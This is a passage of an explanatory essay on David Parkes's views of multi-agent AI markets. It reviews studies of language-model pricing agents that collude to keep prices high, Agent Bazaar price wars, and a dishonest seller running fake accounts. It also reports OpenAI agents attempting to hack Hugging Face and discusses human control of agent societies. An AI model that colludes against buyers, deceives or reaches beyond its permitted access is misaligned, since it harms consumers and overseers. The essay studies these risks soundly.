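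"Fragile" seems too strong a word for the GPT-5-mini results, however, because its mismatched pairs charged more than DeepSeek's best-matched pair. If better models collude more effectively, differences between firms may offer less protection in future, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Oddly, GPT-5-mini's short-sighted sellers charged almost exactly what the product cost them, when a seller seeking immediate profit would have charged about 1.47.

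The results for larger markets also look weaker on inspection. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36 percent too high with three DeepSeek sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, and conclude that more competitors break up collusion. But they measure all three against the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the sellers charged about 46, 23 and 15 percent too much, even though the group of five never settled on a stable price.

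Telling the agents to avoid collusion worked very well, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction, and a regulator could hardly check whether it had. Keppo and colleagues think it is more practical to restrict data sharing between competitors and encourage firms to use different algorithms.

Some sellers will also keep setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) model this case in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. The seller with the lowest price among $N$ sellers takes the whole market, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The AI agents start in an equilibrium, where no seller can gain much by changing its strategy. One seller then switches back to a simple human strategy that, over time, earns nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have.

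If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. A typical seller in a large market earns only a small share of the total, and in an equilibrium it can't earn much more by switching. But the simple strategy always captures a reasonable share of whatever profit the market offers. Both can hold only if the total profit becomes small, which means a low price.

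The limit is 0.85 for two sellers, so the result offers little protection in the markets where collusion is easiest. The result also depends on the AI agents keeping their old strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents know which sellers have switched and adapt to them, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

### Instability and the 2010 flash crash

Parkes came closest to discussing instability himself in his 2015 interview, where he described advertisers' robots whose bids climbed and collapsed. The report by Hammond and colleagues covers the subject at length, and Parkes is one of its 44 authors, but he is listed as an adviser. The report also states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks.

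Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it, like drivers who keep to different sides of the road. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

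They then list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, which makes deception possible and bargains harder to reach.
- Network effects: errors spread from agent to agent, and agents built on the same few models may all fail together.
- Selection pressures: training and competition may favour aggressive or deceptive agents.
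- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: good deals fail if nobody can make a binding promise, but the power to make one also makes threats more credible.
- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers gain new openings, such as malicious instructions that agents pass on to each other.

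Hammond and colleagues' main example of a feedback loop is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold far faster than people could follow. Later research concluded that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues expect more such episodes as fast agents spread, because competition rewards speed, which leaves people less time to step in.

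They also cite research finding that automated bidders in second-price auctions may never settle on honest bids, because they keep adjusting to one another. This matters for Parkes's kind of mechanism design because an incentive-compatible rule doesn't guarantee honest behaviour from programs that are still learning.

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together instead of one at a time, developing secure ways for them to deal with each other, and borrowing from fields such as financial regulation. For markets, they suggest automatic trading halts when prices move too fast, and limits on how often agents update themselves. They also cite Brero and colleagues as one of the few teams that have proposed a remedy for collusion. Their advice on minimum price steps needs more work, because they write in one place that larger steps can hinder collusion and in another that smaller steps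 might, citing the same study both times.

### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found that language models can also set prices too low. Five firms sold the same product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each consumer looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest, and any firm that ran out of money left the market permanently.

When consumers compared three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 percent of those run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. These firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The survivors then raised their prices to about three and a half times cost, so consumers were hurt too. All the firms run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived, charging about twice cost.

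Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost. This helped when each consumer saw only one firm. When consumers compared all five, more than 65 percent of firms still failed, even if every firm had the instruction. Showing consumers more sellers was good for them in the 2022 paper, where sellers could not go bankrupt, but here it made the price war worse. A platform that wants low prices to last may therefore need to watch for prices that are too low as well as too high.

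The bankruptcy rates deserve some caution. The simulation takes 5 percent of each firm's cash every day, which would halve an idle firm's savings in two weeks, so firms cannot build much of a reserve against a bad month. Each rate also comes from only three runs, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

In a second test in the same study, one dishonest seller ran up to nine of the twelve seller accounts in a used-car market and replaced any account whose reputation fell too low. The seller took less than 5 percent of revenue with three fake accounts and 10 to 17 percent with nine. Honest sellers suffered too, because wary buyers made far fewer purchases.

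Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep its prices steady in the first market, and the share of its untrained competitors that survived rose from zero to 68 percent. The trained model also ranked first of 20 on the team's own score for market health, ahead of much larger models, but that score includes measures the training was meant to improve, so the ranking is less impressive than the effect on competitors. The competitors during training were fixed copies of the original model, and Karten and colleagues have not tested whether a steady firm would survive against rivals that learn to exploit it.

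## How does he propose to make agents cooperate and keep people in control?

A firm that keeps its prices steady takes a risk, because its rivals may not do the same. In many such situations, everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each is tempted not to. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents and people reach outcomes that are better for all. Its founding statement is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, published the same year that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted the first workshop on the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the field, defines cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to define those skills fully.

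Parkes belongs to the cooperative AI community but seldom uses the term. He advised on the report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published. The foundation also lists a 2024 grant of $140,000 to him and Matthias Gerstgrasser at Harvard for a project called "Designing Robust Cooperative AI Systems". But the abstract of his Bremen lecture, on IJCAI's site, refers to "multi-agent AI" and "agent societies" and never to cooperative AI.

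The 2024 project dealt with Stackelberg equilibria, in which one party (the leader) commits to a strategy first and the others respond as best they can. The leader may be an agent in the game or the person who designs it. Suppose two delivery firms, Ann's and Ben's, can lend each other a loading bay. Each time, the lender loses 1 and the borrower gains 3. Ben's agent could lend today and Ann's tomorrow, but by tomorrow Ann's agent will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. Ben's agent foresees this and refuses, so both firms get nothing. If Ann's agent can bind itself today to lend tomorrow in return, Ben's agent lends, and each firm has a net gain of 2.

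A leader that has to learn its strategy can't judge a commitment until the others have adapted to it. The platform in Parkes's 2022 paper on collusion was such a leader, so its training rewarded it only after the sellers had adjusted to its rule.

### A science of agent societies

A developer can train agents to cooperate, as Karten and colleagues did with their steady firm, or a designer can change the rules so that even a selfish agent gains by cooperating. Parkes works mostly on the second approach. At the same conference, Nick Jennings, a pioneer of multi-agent systems, also argued that more capable individual agents are not enough, but in his abstract on IJCAI's site he emphasizes "engineering the social dimensions of intelligence", such as negotiation and collective decision-making. The two approaches can work together. Parkes's is better suited to an open market, where nobody can make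 every owner deploy a well-behaved agent, but it needs someone who can enforce the rules.

Parkes wants a science of such rules because, in his view, today's multi-agent software is mostly built by trial and error. Developers may find that a planner, a coder and a tester agent work well together, but they have to experiment again when they replace one of them with a new model. Theory can sometimes spare designers that work. For example, they don't have to test a second-price auction on each new bidder, because bidding honestly is provably every bidder's best strategy.

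Some of this research has begun. The Cooperative AI Foundation has published Emanuel Tewolde's introduction to CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms meant to produce cooperation, along with an agenda for finding out when and why they work. The agenda is closer to what Parkes is asking for, because a ranking of mechanisms on today's agents may not hold for next year's.

### A contract that makes cooperation pay

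Parkes thinks an agent society will need reliable contracts, among other things. An example with invented numbers shows the problem a contract can solve. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

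Now suppose both sign a binding contract under which any defector pays the other 3.

| What the two agents do | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5 and 0 | 2 and 3 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

An agent now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever the other agent does, and 2 or 1 by defecting. Neither agent has to trust the other or even predict what it will do, and both have a good reason to sign.

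The contract depends on somebody noticing the defection. Let $q$ be the probability that a defector is caught and $F$ the payment. Against a cooperator, defecting brings $5 - qF$ on average, so cooperation is better only if

$$qF > 2$$

This condition is also enough when the other agent defects. With a payment of 3, the contract works only if defectors are caught more than two-thirds of the time. If they are caught one time in ten, the payment has to exceed 20.

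Large payments create new problems. An agent with 5 in its account can't pay 20, and its owner may abandon the account and open another, as the dishonest seller did in the used-car simulation. An upfront deposit solves this, but it ties up money and may shut out small firms. An honest agent's partner may also accuse it falsely to collect $F$. Sending the money to a neutral third party removes that incentive without changing the threshold, but the victim of a real defection then gets no compensation.

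Someone also has to define "defect", and no contract can cover every case. An agent that optimises hard will tend to find the gaps. For example, an agent contracted to deliver a data analysis by Friday may deliver a useless one on time. So contracts are probably most useful to agents where the result is easy to check, such as a payment or a delivery, and least useful for the automated science that Parkes uses as his example of an agent society.

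### The same contract in a cartel

The contract would work just as well if the two agents were sellers and "cooperate" meant "keep the price high". Each seller would earn 3 instead of 1, and any seller that undercut the other would have to pay a penalty.

The contract hurts the buyers, who did not sign it. Suppose they gain 6 when both sellers cut their prices and nothing when both keep them high. The contract raises the sellers' combined profit from 2 to 6 but costs the buyers 6, so the group as a whole is worse off by 2.

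The contract also makes collusion easier than it was for the pricing programs in Parkes's 2022 paper, which had to be patient and meet repeatedly. Under a contract, even completely short-sighted sellers who meet once will keep the price high. Better tools for trust between agents could therefore undo some of the protection that impatience and differences between firms now provide. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts the general point that "not all advances in Cooperative AI may be beneficial for everyone".

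The law provides part of the answer, because courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. A signed contract is also much better evidence of price-fixing than the behavior of two programs that learned from their profits to collude. If agents need a court or a platform to enforce their contracts, that institution can refuse to enforce a cartel's contract. This protection disappears if software holds the deposits and pays them out automatically. Sellers may also disguise the agreement, for example by promising to stay out of each other's regions.

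The better reply comes from mechanism design, in which the designer first decides what outcome is good for everyone affected. In the marketplace paper, Parkes and his co-authors trained the platform to maximise what shoppers gained, so the sellers' failure to cooperate counted as a success. The VCG auction's payments apply a similar principle. If the two sellers had to pay the buyers' loss of 6 to gain 4, they would not sign.

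That reply is right in principle but hard to apply. Somebody has to estimate the buyers' loss, which brings back the problem of private information. A regulator would also have to ignore some harms. A seller with a better product takes money from its rivals, and charging it for that would suppress the competition that buyers want.

### Who controls the agents?

According to GI's account of the lecture, Parkes emphasised that agent societies are deeply embedded in human society. 林 reports his conclusion that these societies will need governance and mechanisms of human control to steer them towards desirable behaviour. To show why it matters to control what agents can do, he cited the attempt by OpenAI agents to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models.

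The contract leaves an agent free to defect but makes it pay if it does. Another tool is to limit what the agent can do. Payments suit harms that are small enough to repay. If an agent with a deposit of 20 can cause damage of 1,000, the deposit will not cover the damage and may not deter the agent, so it is safer to deny the agent the access it would need. Limits also help when damage happens quickly, because a fine or a court case comes only afterwards. In a discussion of "rogue AI" for AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich recalled the common experience of a program that damages the file system before its user can stop it.

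Parkes's remarks cover two kinds of control that can conflict: the control an owner wants over her own agent, and the control society wants over what all the agents do together. He thinks nobody yet knows how to specify the first kind properly. Solving that problem would not solve the second, because a seller with perfect control over its agent could order it to join a cartel. Bariach and Law (2026) argue similarly in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world the agents share.

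Parkes has published little about who should control the whole society of agents. Mechanism design usually assumes a well-intentioned designer with the power to set the rules, but in a real marketplace the designer is often a company with its own interests. Andrea Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers an arrangement, suggested by existing markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. For the contract above, a platform could hold the deposits, an independent auditor could decide whether anyone had defected, and a regulator could decide which contracts to allow. Baronchelli would judge such a system by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

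This test is hard to meet because it may be unclear whom to hold responsible. In 2015, Parkes raised the question of liability using the example of a single agent that bought up a drug. When many agents cause harm together, each may have done something harmless on its own. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind explores one possible answer with the philosopher Christian List. List helped develop the idea that a company or a state can be an agent with goals of its own. If a swarm of AI agents also qualifies, the law might be able to hold the group responsible, much as it does with companies. That would help most when the agents have one owner, because a group whose members work for rival firms has no shared funds to pay a fine.

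### How separate should agent markets be?

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ask how far agent markets should be separated from the human economy. They call such a market a "sandbox economy" and describe it along two dimensions. It can be intentional (someone designed it) or emergent (it grew up by itself), and it can be permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily its effects spread into the human economy. A company that lets its agents trade computing time for tokens that are worthless elsewhere has an intentional and fairly impermeable economy. Shopping agents that spend their owners' money belong to a permeable one.

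Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for a vast agent economy that is emergent and highly permeable. They expect it to allow unprecedented coordination, but also to threaten the wider economy's stability and worsen inequality. The flash crash of 2010 shows why permeability matters for stability, since the trading programs were exchanging real shares and therefore caused real losses.

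They agree with Parkes that people should design these markets deliberately, and like him they use auctions to allocate resources. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Parkes has also worked at DeepMind, and he and three of the paper's seven authors contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues.

Parkes starts from a society of agents that is already embedded in human society and asks what rules it needs. The main difference is that Tomašev and colleagues also treat the degree of embedding as a design choice. This addition is useful because a barrier between the agents and human society can limit the damage from a failure that the rules' designer did not foresee.

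Separation weakens Parkes's contracts, however. Suppose the agents' gains are in real money, but a defector pays its 3 in tokens worth only half as much outside the market. The payment is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 needed to deter defection, even if every defector is caught. The more completely a market is sealed off, the less its penalties matter to the people who own the agents. A sealed market is therefore a good place to test rules, or to trade things useful only inside it, but it can't replace a market in which people buy food or hire contractors.

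Tomašev and colleagues also focus more than Parkes does on who gets what. A VCG auction gives an item to whoever would pay most for it, so a rich person can outbid a poor one who needs it more. For example, one remedy could be to give everyone's agent the same number of tokens for the year. If Ann and Ben both want the last medical appointment of the day, Ben's agent can then win by spending more of his tokens on it, however much money Ann has. Parkes's methods could run such an auction too, but they do not determine how many tokens each person should have. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", markets set up to coordinate agents around a shared goal, whereas Parkes's pencil makers need no shared goal.

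Parkes predicts, according to 林's report, that the right economic building blocks, mechanisms and contracts for coordinating agent societies will exist within ten years. The forecast leaves open whether anyone will adopt them. Auction theory has progressed slowly since Myerson, which is a reason for caution. But Parkes uses neural networks to search for rules that work well without first solving the theory, so the forecast is plausible if "right" means good enough to use.

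Ten years may still be too late to shape the first agent markets if Tomašev and colleagues are right that these markets are already forming on their own. Baronchelli finds that warning persuasive and is alarmed that nobody seems to be in charge. Google changed its advertising auction after bidding robots had arrived, but it owned the whole market and could change the payment rule on its own. An economy spread across many platforms has no single owner who could make such a change.
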